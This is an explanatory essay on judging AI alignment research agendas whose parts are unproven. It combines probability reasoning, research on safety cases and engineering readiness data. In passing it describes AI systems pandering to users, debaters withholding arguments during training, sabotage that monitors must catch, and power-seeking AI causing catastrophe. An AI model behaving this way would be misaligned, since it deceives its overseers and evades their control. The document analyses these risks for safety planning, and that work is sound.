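# Judging alignment agendas that need several unproven components to all work

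## What it means for a safety plan to need several unproven components

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines AI alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. According to the paper, current work in practice deals only with behaviour, because scientists still know little about what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have.

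Training can fail to produce the behaviour the developer intended in two ways. In reward misspecification, the developer rewards the wrong thing, as when a chatbot rewarded for pleasing its users learns to pander to their opinions. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right, but the system still learns a different goal that shows only in situations unlike its training.

An alignment agenda is a research programme with a stated plan for making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. The plan usually needs several components, which can be techniques, theorems, tools or empirical assumptions. Many of these components have worked only in small experiments or on systems weaker than the ones they are meant for, and some exist only on paper. Anyone judging an agenda therefore has to judge several unproven components together.

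### The main techniques

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a default step in training language models. People rate a model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI does some or all of the rating, following written principles known as a constitution. RLHF works well as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. If a model wrote a million lines of very complicated code, human raters could not reliably tell whether the program followed the user's intentions or was safe to run (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*). AI raters might do better, but Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, knew of no demonstration in which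 the rating model was much weaker than the model it rated.

That limit is the reason for research on scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people, or weaker AI systems, supervise systems more capable than themselves. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Researchers hope that an equally capable opponent will expose a flaw that the judge would have missed alone. The evidence so far is mixed. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) report in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that debate improved judges' accuracy in experiments where the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but had not done so where the debaters had little or no extra information.

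Iterated amplification (or iterated distillation and amplification) starts with a person splitting a hard task into easier ones and giving those to AI assistants. Developers then train a new assistant to match what the person and the old assistants achieved together, and repeat the cycle. Dung and Mai knew of no leading system trained this way, and attributed this to the cost of having a person break up every task.

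Weak-to-strong generalisation is the tendency of a capable model to outperform the weaker supervisor whose labels it learns from. Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, tested it by letting small models play the part of the human supervisor. They measured the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

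A score of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a score of 1 means that the poor labels did not hurt its performance. GPT-4, learning from a model at the level of GPT-2, typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when the training objective included an extra term that favoured confident predictions. Recovery was particularly poor on predicting which answers people prefer (reward modelling), the task RLHF depends on.

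Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. In one branch, representation engineering, researchers look for patterns of internal activity that go with a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them to change the model's behaviour. Casper and colleagues write that some developers already use interpretability to supplement their alignment tests, but that it is unclear how often the newer techniques beat simpler ones.

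*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different kind of system, called Scientist AI, that would have no goals to pursue in the world. A world model would generate theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Its intended uses are speeding up science, checking the actions that other AI systems propose, and helping researchers build more capable AI more safely. Dung and Mai expect such systems to be substantially less capable than ordinary ones for the foreseeable future, which would give companies a reason not to adopt them.

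### Conjunctive and redundant plans

A plan is conjunctive if it fails whenever any of its components fails. Suppose a company wants to use a Scientist AI as a guardrail on an AI agent, a system that acts on its own. The agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, and software blocks the action if the estimate is too high. This protects people only if the estimates are accurate for the actions that matter, the Scientist AI has no hidden aims, and the agent cannot act without the check. Each added requirement can only lower the chance that the plan succeeds.

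A redundant plan succeeds if at least one of several safeguards holds. For example, the developer of a model that could help a criminal break into computer networks can train it to refuse requests for such help, run a monitor that detects attempts to get round the refusals, and restrict the riskiest abilities to vetted users. If each measure can stop the attack alone, the criminal has to defeat all of them. This approach is called defence in depth, and the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes developers adopting it across training, deployment and later monitoring.

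How much it helps to stack safeguards depends on whether they fail independently. Dung and Mai imagine ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always coincided. A shared failure, which engineers call a common-cause failure, happens when one condition makes several components fail at once.

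Most serious plans are partly redundant and partly conjunctive. Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), is a good example because it sets out its assumptions. It describes two lines of defence against a misaligned system. The first is to train a model that has the intended goals. The second, in case the first fails, is to treat the model as an untrusted insider, with monitoring and limits on what it can reach, so that a misaligned model still cannot do severe harm. The two lines are redundant with each other, but the training line is closer to conjunctive, since it needs a reliable way of judging the model's outputs, a way of training on those judgements, and enough coverage that the model also behaves well in unfamiliar situations.

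Underneath both lines lies an assumption that Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity: general capabilities will not make large jumps while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They rely on it because it lets developers test their methods as capabilities rise and find mistaken assumptions along the way. A sudden jump could leave the training methods and the monitors untested at the same moment. In outline the plan therefore reads:

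approximate continuity AND (an aligned model OR effective containment)

The two lines of defence may also share a component. Shah and colleagues want to use AI systems to help people judge other AI systems' outputs, a form of scalable oversight that they call amplified oversight. It supplies the training signal for the aligned model, and may also supply the more powerful monitors that examine suspicious cases after deployment. If its judgements were bad, both defences would suffer, although limits on the model's access would remain. Shah and colleagues state this connection openly. An unstated dependence, through which a change or failure in one component alters another without warning, is a hidden coupling. It can make a plan look more redundant than it is.

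### Three separate doubts

People who call a plan unproven may doubt that researchers can make each component work, that the components will be ready in time, or that they will work together on systems more capable than those they were tested on. Evidence that reduces one of these doubts can leave the others unchanged.

Researchers do not yet know whether several of the components can work at all. The debate plan, for instance, needs evidence that the debaters are not holding back strong arguments during training to keep developers from reinforcing those arguments. Buhl and colleagues call this evidence an exploration guarantee. They list several ideas for obtaining one but say they do not currently know how. Mathematical proofs of safety are in a similar position, since Casper and colleagues judge that current methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced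 models. Engineers grade a technology's progress by technology readiness level (TRL), a nine-step scale from basic principles observed (1) to proven in actual operation (9).

A sound method can also arrive too late. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. They acknowledge that some approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but find it unclear whether those will be ready in time. They therefore mostly choose measures that fit into existing training methods and that a developer could put in place quickly, and they accept that these are imperfect. They still recommend some investment in slower research, including formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of software. The choice between quick measures and slower research depends on how fast safety research and AI in general are expected to progress. A common way to forecast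 how long a project will take is to look up a reference class, a set of finished projects similar enough for their outcomes to serve as a guide.

Separately developed components must also be integrated into one working system, and two techniques that each succeed in their own experiments may have no obvious way of being combined in one model. Dung and Mai find that RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation and interpretability combine fairly easily, because they all fit the usual sequence in which a model acquires most of its abilities first and developers adjust its behaviour afterwards. They read debate and iterated amplification as assuming that a system learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process. Scientist AI requires new designs and training methods.

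Even a single component can become harder to make work as models grow more capable. Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their experiments may have been too easy. Future models may know human behaviour so well that they learn to reproduce their human supervisors' mistakes, whereas the strong models of 2023 were less able to reproduce the mistakes of the small models that supervised them. GPT-4 had also learned from text by people who were good at the tasks being tested, so the knowledge that the small models' labels had to elicit was already easy to access. Superhuman knowledge might be harder to elicit.

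A later result on the same problem shows how much less effective a method can be in ordinary use than in the laboratory. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* compares people with the company's Claude model at improving weak-to-strong training. Two researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. After five further days and 800 cumulative hours of work, a team of Claude instances reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Both scores come from small models, one of roughly half a billion parameters supervising one of four billion. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gains then vanished in production, so the component failed to transfer before anyone had tried to combine it with others.

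### Research agendas and safety cases

A developer who wants to release a system needs an argument about that system, however promising the research behind it. Fields such as nuclear power and aviation use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope specifies the system and its conditions of use, the objectives define what counts as safe enough, and the arguments link the evidence to the objectives. In the paper's illustration, the yearly chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. A safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe. Usually the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it,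 and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes arguments that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that sufficiently strong controls hold it in check, and that it is trustworthy although it could do harm. For much more powerful AI, it adds a fourth argument, deference to credible AI advisers. A developer can combine these, so some parts of a safety case may need every argument to hold, while others need only one of several. A defeater is a specific doubt that would break a step in the safety case if it were left unresolved.

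An agenda needs a different test from a safety case, because it is a bet on future results. Shah and colleagues call their approach a research agenda and a roadmap, with many problems still open. Such a bet can be worth making at poor odds if success would matter enough, and researchers can look for a substitute if they find that a component does not work. It makes little sense to reject an agenda merely because its components are unproven, since the purpose of the research is to find out whether they work. But if a safety case relies on a monitor that catches sabotage, and the evidence shows only that such a monitor might be possible, the argument is missing a step and the case fails, even if the research is promising.

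The debate sketch by Buhl and colleagues falls between the two. It has the form of a safety case, with four main claims that must all hold, but the system is hypothetical and much of the evidence would have to come from future work. They do not think anyone can currently use it to make a strong argument. It is useful for planning, because writing out the finished argument shows which evidence is missing. They also suggest that several independent arguments might together make a decent case even if each has flaws.

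Safety engineers object to drawing the line at release. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that most safety cases for advanced AI justify a finished model by reporting that tests found nothing wrong with it. In established practice, they say, work on the safety case begins with development and continues until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its design, and testing is only one step in showing that it is safe. On that view, the choice of training data or model design already belongs in the safety case, years before there is anything to deploy, and a developer who picks an agenda also picks what evidence will later exist. The burden of proof does not change, and at each stage the case has to rest on what the developer can show by then.

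## How the chances of separate components combine

### The product rule

Suppose a plan needs both a monitor that detects sabotage by an AI system and a response procedure that limits the damage after an alarm. An assessor gives each an 80% chance of working, which includes being ready in time. Out of 1,000 equally likely research outcomes, the monitor works in 800. If the response procedure works in 720 of those 800, the plan succeeds in 72% of all outcomes.

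This calculation relies on a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. The usual notation is P(B | A), the probability of B given A, and its definition is P(A and B) / P(A). Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the product rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

In the example that is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The 0.9 is higher than the procedure's overall 80% because the procedure works in only 80 of the 200 cases where the monitor fails. Both might depend, say, on the same understanding of how models hide what they are doing. For a plan with n components, the rule applies repeatedly:

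P(all succeed) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × … × P(Aₙ | all the earlier ones)

Two events are independent if learning the outcome of one does not change the probability of the other. P(B | A) then equals P(B), and the assessor can multiply the separate chances. For the monitor and the procedure, that would give 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is too low because the two tend to succeed together.

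### Limits that hold under any dependence

Often nobody knows how strongly the components of a plan depend on one another. The separate chances still set limits on the answer. The whole plan cannot be more likely to succeed than its least likely component, so the smallest p is a ceiling. For the floor, add up the chances of failure. The chance that at least one component fails is at most the sum of the separate chances of failure, which is n minus the sum of the p's. Subtracting that from 1 gives the lower limit, and since no probability can be negative, the full statement (one of the Fréchet inequalities) is:

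max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest p

If five components each have a 0.8 chance of working and are independent, the chance that all five work is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If they are not independent, the chance can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. It is 0.8 if all five fail in the same fifth of cases, and 0 if each fails in a different fifth, because then one component fails in every case.

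| Chance of each of five components | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The range narrows quickly as the components get more reliable. At 99% each, an engineer can ignore dependence and be off by at most a few percentage points. At 80%, which would be optimistic for many components of alignment agendas, dependence affects the estimate more than almost anything else. Five independent components would each need about a 98% chance of working to give the plan a 90% chance.

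### Correlation helps one kind of plan and hurts the other

A redundant plan's chance of success is 1 − P(all fail). For two components, there is a simple link to the conjunctive case:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If the separate chances of A and B stay fixed, anything that makes them more likely to succeed together makes it less likely that at least one succeeds. In the opening example, correlation raised the chance that both work from 0.64 to 0.72. If the plan had needed only one of them, the same correlation would have lowered its chance of success from 0.96 to 0.88.

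The effect grows with the number of components. Suppose five components all depend on one condition, such as approximate continuity in AI capabilities, which holds with probability 0.9. If it does not hold, all five fail. If it holds, each works independently with probability 0.89, so each has an overall chance of about 0.8. A plan that needs all five then has a 0.50 chance of success, compared with 0.33 if the components were independent. A plan that needs only one of the five has a 0.90 chance instead of 0.9997, so its chance of failure rises from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 10.

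A shared weakness is still undesirable, since both plans would do better if their components worked whether or not capabilities jumped. Correlation can also be negative. If two components compete for the same researchers or computing power, finishing one may delay the other, and a plan that needs both has a lower chance of success than if the components were independent.

In outline, Google DeepMind's plan needs approximate continuity and at least one of two defences, an aligned model or effective containment. With made-up chances of 0.9 for continuity and 0.7 for each defence once continuity holds, the plan has an 82% chance of success if the defences fail independently (0.9 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.3)). If they always fail together, the chance falls to 63% (0.9 × 0.7). Experiments are needed to find out how often real safety techniques fail together.

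### Where a spare helps most

Researchers can add partial redundancy to a conjunctive plan by developing a spare, a second component that could do the same job. Kettelle considered a system with several stages, all of which must work, and one or more interchangeable components at each stage. If stage i has nᵢ components, each of which works with probability aᵢ, and all failures are independent, the stage works with probability 1 − (1 − aᵢ)^nᵢ. The probability that the whole system works is the product of these probabilities over all the stages. Each component also has a cost, so the planner has to decide where a spare is worth buying.

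A plan that needs three independent components to work, with chances of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.5, has a 0.38 chance of working. Adding an independent backup for the weakest component, itself 50% likely to work, raises that component's chance to 0.75 and the plan's to 0.57. If the same effort went into a backup for the strongest component, and that backup were 95% likely to work, the plan's chance would rise only to about 0.40. Even making the strongest component certain to work would raise it no higher than 0.40. In general, an independent backup as likely to work as the original multiplies the plan's chance by 2 − p, where p is the original component's chance of working. Here, that factor is 1.5 for the weakest component and 1.05 for the strongest.

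The spare helps only when the original fails, so how much it helps depends on its chance of working in those cases. Suppose the spare for the weakest component works in 20% of them, because both methods rely on the same questionable assumption. The stage's chance of success then rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the plan's from 0.38 to 0.46. A research group looking for a backup to a weak component therefore has reason to prefer a method with different assumptions, even if that method looks somewhat less promising by itself.

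### Which component to test first

When a single failure would end the plan, the order of research affects how much work is wasted. Operations researchers call choosing this order the sequential testing problem. For a system that needs all its parts, the rule given in Ünlüyurt's review *Sequential testing problem* (2025) is to test them in increasing order of c/q, where c is the cost of a test and q is the probability that the part fails it, and to stop at the first failure.

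Two tests are enough to show why. Doing test 1 first has an expected cost of c₁ + (1 − q₁)c₂, because test 2 is needed only if the first component passes. The other order has an expected cost of c₂ + (1 − q₂)c₁. The first is smaller exactly when c₁/q₁ is smaller than c₂/q₂. In a longer sequence, swapping any two neighbouring tests that are in the wrong order lowers the expected cost.

For example, an agenda might need suitable training data, a way of detecting hidden reasoning, and a proof. Checking the data would take 2 months, with a 10% chance of finding it unsuitable. The detection experiment would take 4 months, with a 50% chance of failure, and attempting the proof would take 15 months, with a 60% chance of failure. Dividing each time by the chance of failure gives 20, 8 and 25, so the detection experiment comes first because it has the lowest ratio.

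| Order of tests | Expected months of work |
|---|---|
| Detection, data, proof (lowest c/q first) | 11.75 |
| Data, detection, proof (cheapest first) | 12.35 |
| Proof, detection, data (most likely to fail first) | 17.00 |

The plan's chance of passing everything is 18% in each order. Only the amount of work before the bad news changes.

Jacob Steinhardt's essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* applies similar reasoning to research projects. Steinhardt used to do the easy parts of a project first, then meet an obstacle in the hard part that forced him to throw the whole plan away. In one of his examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, and a hard one takes 4 hours and succeeds 40% of the time. If a failure becomes apparent only at the end of a task, the easy task should come first, because that order saves an average of 24 minutes, compared with 18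 for the other. But if failures tend to show up partway through, at a constant rate, the hard task should come first, because its failure rate per hour is slightly higher.

More broadly, Steinhardt recommends looking for a low-effort test of each component before completing any of them. A team can temporarily replace a difficult component with a stand-in that has an unfair advantage, such as information that would not be available in real use. If the system still performs badly, there is little point in building the real component. He also warns that a failed experiment may have tried only a tiny fraction of the ways to implement an idea, so researchers should find out why it failed before abandoning the approach.

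That warning matters for alignment research, where one negative result seldom proves that a component is impossible. The c/q rule assumes that each test shows conclusively whether a component works and that the outcomes are independent. When the outcomes depend on each other, finding the best order is NP-complete, so no known efficient method is guaranteed to find it in every case. Ünlüyurt does report a method whose expected cost is at most four times the optimum. For a redundant plan, where one success is enough, the tester should begin with the component that has the lowest ratio of cost to probability of success.

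### People overestimate conjunctions

Most people judge a plan without doing these calculations, and experiments have found that they make a consistent error. In Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), participants chose between a gamble on one simple event and a gamble on a combination of such events. Their judgements were biased towards the probability of the individual events, so they overestimated the chance that all the events would happen (a conjunction) and underestimated the chance that at least one would (a disjunction).

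Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, used an experiment with three gambles to illustrate anchoring, the tendency to start from an available number and adjust too little. In the simple gamble, participants drew one marble from a bag that was half red and half white, and won if it was red. In the conjunctive gamble, the bag was 90% red, and participants had to draw red seven times in a row, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred this gamble to the simple one, although its chance of winning was 0.9⁷, or 48%, against 50%. In the disjunctive gamble, the bag was 10% red, and participants needed at least one red marble in seven draws. People preferred the simple gamble to this one, although its chance of winning was lower, at 50% against 52%.

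Since the gambles differ by only two percentage points, these choices show the direction of the error more clearly than its size. Tversky and Kahneman applied the finding to planning. A project such as developing a new product needs a series of things to go right, and each may be likely even when overall success is not. People can also underestimate how likely a complex system with many essential parts is to fail.

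A related error appears in the Linda problem, in which participants read a description of a woman that suggests a political activist. Many judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, even though a conjunction cannot be more probable than one of its parts. *Debating the conjunction fallacy* describes a version in which participants chose which statement they would rather bet $10 on. The error was less common in this version, but 56% of the 60 participants still made it. The added detail fits the description and makes the story more convincing, and a detailed research roadmap could have a similar effect on its readers.

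Psychologists have found the bias harder to explain than to demonstrate. In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, Beyth-Marom (1981) varied whether the events were repeated or unique and whether one caused another. She concluded that people use different strategies to judge conjunctions, so there may be no standard correction for an assessor to apply to someone else's estimate.

### The multiple stage fallacy

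An assessor who does multiply can still arrive at too low an estimate. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple stage fallacy" for listing many stages on the way to an outcome, assigning each a probability, and multiplying them into a small number. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given each a 50% chance, for a combined chance of 1 in 64, or about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets implied 74%.

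Yudkowsky's most important criticism was that people fail to condition on the earlier stages. If Trump has won the first four stages, he is a much stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so the probabilities for the later stages should be higher. Even people who know this rule tend to update too little when the success is only imagined. In the example of five components with a shared condition, the condition must hold once the first component has worked, so the correct probabilities are 0.80 for the first and 0.89 for each of the other four. An assessor who enters 0.80 for all five gets 0.33 instead of 0.50.

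People may also overlook other routes to the same outcome, so a stage they list is not necessary. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, particularly if they have read about overconfidence. The market price for Trump implied about 90% for one remaining stage and 80% for the other, and few commentators would have offered such high figures unprompted. Multiplying cautious probabilities across enough stages can make anything look improbable. The wiki article *multiple stage fallacy* adds that such an argument may be more persuasive to readers who have learned about the conjunction fallacy.

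One surprising nomination is weak evidence for a general fallacy, and Yudkowsky conceded that a low initial estimate might have been reasonable. He also criticised Jeff Kaufman for estimating the chance that cryonics (preserving the dead at low temperature in the hope of reviving them) would work from a long list of stages. Kaufman replied beneath the post that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had left out other routes because one was much more likely than the rest. He wanted more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. Another reader quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters used this approach all the time.

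Another commenter explained why conditioning is difficult even for a careful person. Kaufman's figures implied about a 3% chance that a patient would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that happened, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would improve the odds of nearly every later step. It is hard for anyone to work through all such explanations for about 30 events.

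### Carlsmith's estimate and Soares's reply

Both errors are at issue in a debate about the risk from AI. In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then a senior research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power against their developers' intentions would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some powerful tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would serve those plans. His argument had six premises, and he gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute responded with his own quick estimates in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

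| Premise, assuming those above it | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some of the systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 40% | 95% |
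| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 69% |

Soares argued that trying to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps drives the answer towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares's own estimate also changed with the number of steps, and he reached 77% with a shorter version of the argument that had three premises. Carlsmith got about 5% from both versions, but this is weak evidence that he avoided the problem, because he deliberately made his numbers consistent.

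The number of stages cannot explain most of the disagreement, however, since Carlsmith and Soares reached 5% and 69% from the same six premises. Soares's product is about 13 times Carlsmith's, and a factor of more than five comes from two premises, on how hard safe systems are to build and whether serious damage would lead to a complete loss of control. Soares recognised large disagreements about the facts. He expected few failures to be severe enough to cost a trillion dollars yet still leave humanity in charge, and he doubted that society would learn from one.

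Carlsmith used conditional probabilities, although he may not have raised the later ones enough. In his exchange with Soares, he said he was considering changing the fifth premise to reflect a stronger link between trillion-dollar damage and total disempowerment. He had acknowledged from the start that catastrophe could come by routes outside his premises, but he would add only a percentage point or two for them. Four of his six figures are between 40% and 65%, which fits the complaint about middling numbers but does not prove them wrong. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

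Carlsmith defended the method by arguing that some claims really are conjunctive. To predict that a person will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating him, one should multiply the probabilities. The skill is in dividing an argument at its real uncertainties. If one factor, such as the strength of a candidate's campaigning, affects several premises, it should become a premise itself.

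Soares also objected to which outcome was broken into a list of requirements. Someone could instead write that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and the research culture is competent. Multiplying cautious figures of 50%, 75% and 60% would then give a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares (2022) developed this argument in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He wrote that survival requires favourable conditions in the world, a technical solution, and organisations able to recognise and use it, with further requirements under each heading. Failure at any of them could be enough for ruin, which he considered more than 90% likely within our lifetimes.

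This argument is open to the same criticism as Carlsmith's, and Soares accepted part of it. His requirements are correlated, mainly because they depend on how competent humanity turns out to be, so the chance of survival is greater than the product of the separate chances. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is highly competent. If it is, it meets each of ten requirements with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.3. The overall chance of meeting any one requirement is then 0.36. Multiplying ten of those chances gives about 1 in 27,000, but the true chance of meeting all ten is about 3.5%. Adding more requirements would not remove the chance that Soares is wrong about human competence.

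Some of the requirements can also substitute for each other. Soares noted that a very good technical solution might make up for badly run organisations. Carlsmith similarly noted of the three-part survival argument that there is some chance of surviving without all three. titotal, a commenter on the 2022 post, pointed out that Soares had treated it as nearly certain that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, without listing this as a premise. An argument can therefore list too few requirements as well as too many.

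### Applying the two warnings to an alignment agenda

The most important question about each component of an alignment agenda is whether the plan could continue without it. The conjunction bias is the greater danger when the components are all necessary and different specialists have judged each one separately. A reader who finds each of the four main claims in the debate safety case plausible should still be less confident in the case as a whole. A developer close to release, who has already chosen the components and has little time to replace one, should likewise be less confident in the whole plan.

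The multiple stage fallacy is a greater danger early in a research programme, when a list of components often describes only the route that the researchers currently favour. If interpretability fails to expose hidden aims, they may find another kind of evidence that does, so the assessor should estimate the chance that any method will succeed, not just interpretability. An assessor should suspect the fallacy when the list contains many overlapping steps, or when someone hostile to the agenda drew it up and gave every step a probability near 50%.

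In either case the assessor can ask the specialists for conditional estimates, such as how likely the third component would be to work if the first two had. If these estimates barely differ from the unconditional ones, the specialists should be able to explain why the earlier successes would have taught them so little. If they are much higher, the components probably share some common factor, which deserves its own estimate. The same factor may also connect the plan's backups, in which case the correlation raises the chance that all the required components work but lowers the chance that at least one backup does.

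## Readiness levels and what immature components have cost

To estimate a component's chance of working in time, an assessor needs to know how developed it is. Engineers usually record this as a technology readiness level. NASA introduced the scale in the 1980s to judge whether a technology was mature enough to go into a system, and to compare technologies of different types. The US Department of Defense (DoD) uses it too, and auditors and academics have checked whether projects that start with technologies at low readiness levels run later and cost more.

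### The nine levels

Each readiness level corresponds to a kind of evidence. The table follows the definitions in Ritschel, Drylie and colleagues (2021), *Exploring Performance in Science and Technology Programs*.

| Level | What researchers have | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Published research on the principle |
| 2 | An idea for an application | Papers that outline the use and analyse it |
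| 3 | Proof of concept | Laboratory measurements of separate elements, compared with predictions |
| 4 | Components that work together in a laboratory | Tests of a breadboard (a rough working assembly) |
| 5 | Components that work in a relevant environment | Tests with realistic supporting parts in simulated operating conditions |
| 6 | A prototype that works in a relevant environment | Tests of a prototype close to the final performance, weight and volume |
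| 7 | A prototype that works in the operational environment | Tests in an aircraft, in a vehicle or in space |
| 8 | A finished, qualified system | Tests of the final version across the expected range of conditions |
| 9 | A system with a record of successful missions | Reports from actual use |

A technology can reach level 4 with improvised parts on a laboratory bench, as long as the parts work together. The engineers should also estimate how this bench version and its results differ from what the final system needs. For level 5, they have to add realistic supporting parts, simulate the conditions of use, and explain how the simulated conditions differ from the real ones. An unchanged technology can therefore do well at level 4 and fail at level 5, because the supporting parts and test conditions are different. At level 6, engineers test a prototype that resembles the final product, which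 the definitions describe as a major step up.

Nuclear engineering has its own version of this step. Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley (2012), in *It's All Rocket Science*, studied US projects to stabilise nuclear material left over from weapons production. The projects' maturity scale put a "cold" demonstration, without the radioactive material, before a "hot" one, first for the basic process and later for a prototype at the site where it would operate. The hot test shows whether the cold test, which is cheap and safe, was a good enough imitation. Crépin and colleagues found that the times these technologies took to move between levels were very similar to NASA's.

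A level describes a technology in one particular use. A battery might be at level 9 in a laptop and level 4 in a spacecraft. The level also records only what engineers have achieved so far. One technology at level 6 may still need long and expensive development, while another at level 2 may be easy to develop (El-Khoury and Kenley, 2014, *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*), so other engineers have devised separate measures of the remaining difficulty. The definitions also need adapting to each field. Heder (2017) found that the scale became less concrete as it spread beyond space programmes, and warned that applicants for European Union research money could abuse it where no field-specific guide existed.

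### Delays and overruns in programmes that started early

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, compared the planned and actual durations of 28 NASA programmes. They defined the slip as a share of the original plan:

relative slip = (final duration − first estimate) / first estimate

Each programme's level was the average of its components' levels at the start, weighted by cost and rounded down, so an average of 4.62 counted as level 4. The curve fitted to the mean slip at each level was 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × level).

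| Level at start | Mean slip | Slip on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 88% |
| 5 | 57% | 50% |
| 6 | 20% | 29% |
| 7 | 19% | 16% |
| 8 | 7% | 9% |

At these rates, a five-year plan would take almost nine years from level 4 and about five years and four months from level 8.

The curve accounts for 94% of the variation in the five averages in the table (R² = 0.94), but each average covers only about six programmes. Programmes that started at the same level had very different results. At least one at every level finished almost on time, even at levels 4 and 5, which surprised Dubos and colleagues. They suspected these programmes had put a generous margin into their first estimates but could not check. In their model, the worst slip at a given level is about two and a half times the average, or roughly 210% at level 4.

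Military programmes had a similar record. *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), compares weapon programmes by whether their critical technologies were mature when system development began. In programmes where all of them were mature, the estimated cost of research and development later rose by an average of 2.6%, and the average delay was less than a month. In programmes where some were immature, the averages were 32.3% and more than 20 months.

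GAO called a technology mature if it had worked in a realistic environment, while DoD policy required only a relevant environment, which is one readiness level lower. Programmes that met the DoD's standard had average cost growth of 8.4%. Only 16% of programmes met GAO's standard, so the best figures come from a small minority that may also have been easier in other ways.

Both studies show average outcomes for programmes that went ahead, so they are less informative about technologies that never worked. El-Khoury and Kenley note the same limit in another NASA dataset, on how long 19 aeronautical technologies took to mature. All 19 had reached at least level 6, so the data cannot show how often technologies are abandoned. This is a serious gap for alignment research, because some of its components may turn out to be impossible.

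Among the same 19 technologies, the tiltrotor accounts for almost all of the drop in schedule uncertainty between levels 5 and 6. For the technologies with complete histories, the standard deviation of the time still needed to reach level 9 was more than 10 years at level 5 but only 5.6 years at level 6. El-Khoury and Kenley took this drop as support for waiting until a technology is fairly mature. The tiltrotor, used in the V-22 Osprey aircraft, took 22 years to get from level 5 to level 6. Without it, the published durations give a standard deviation of about 4.6 years at level 5 and 4.4 at level 6.

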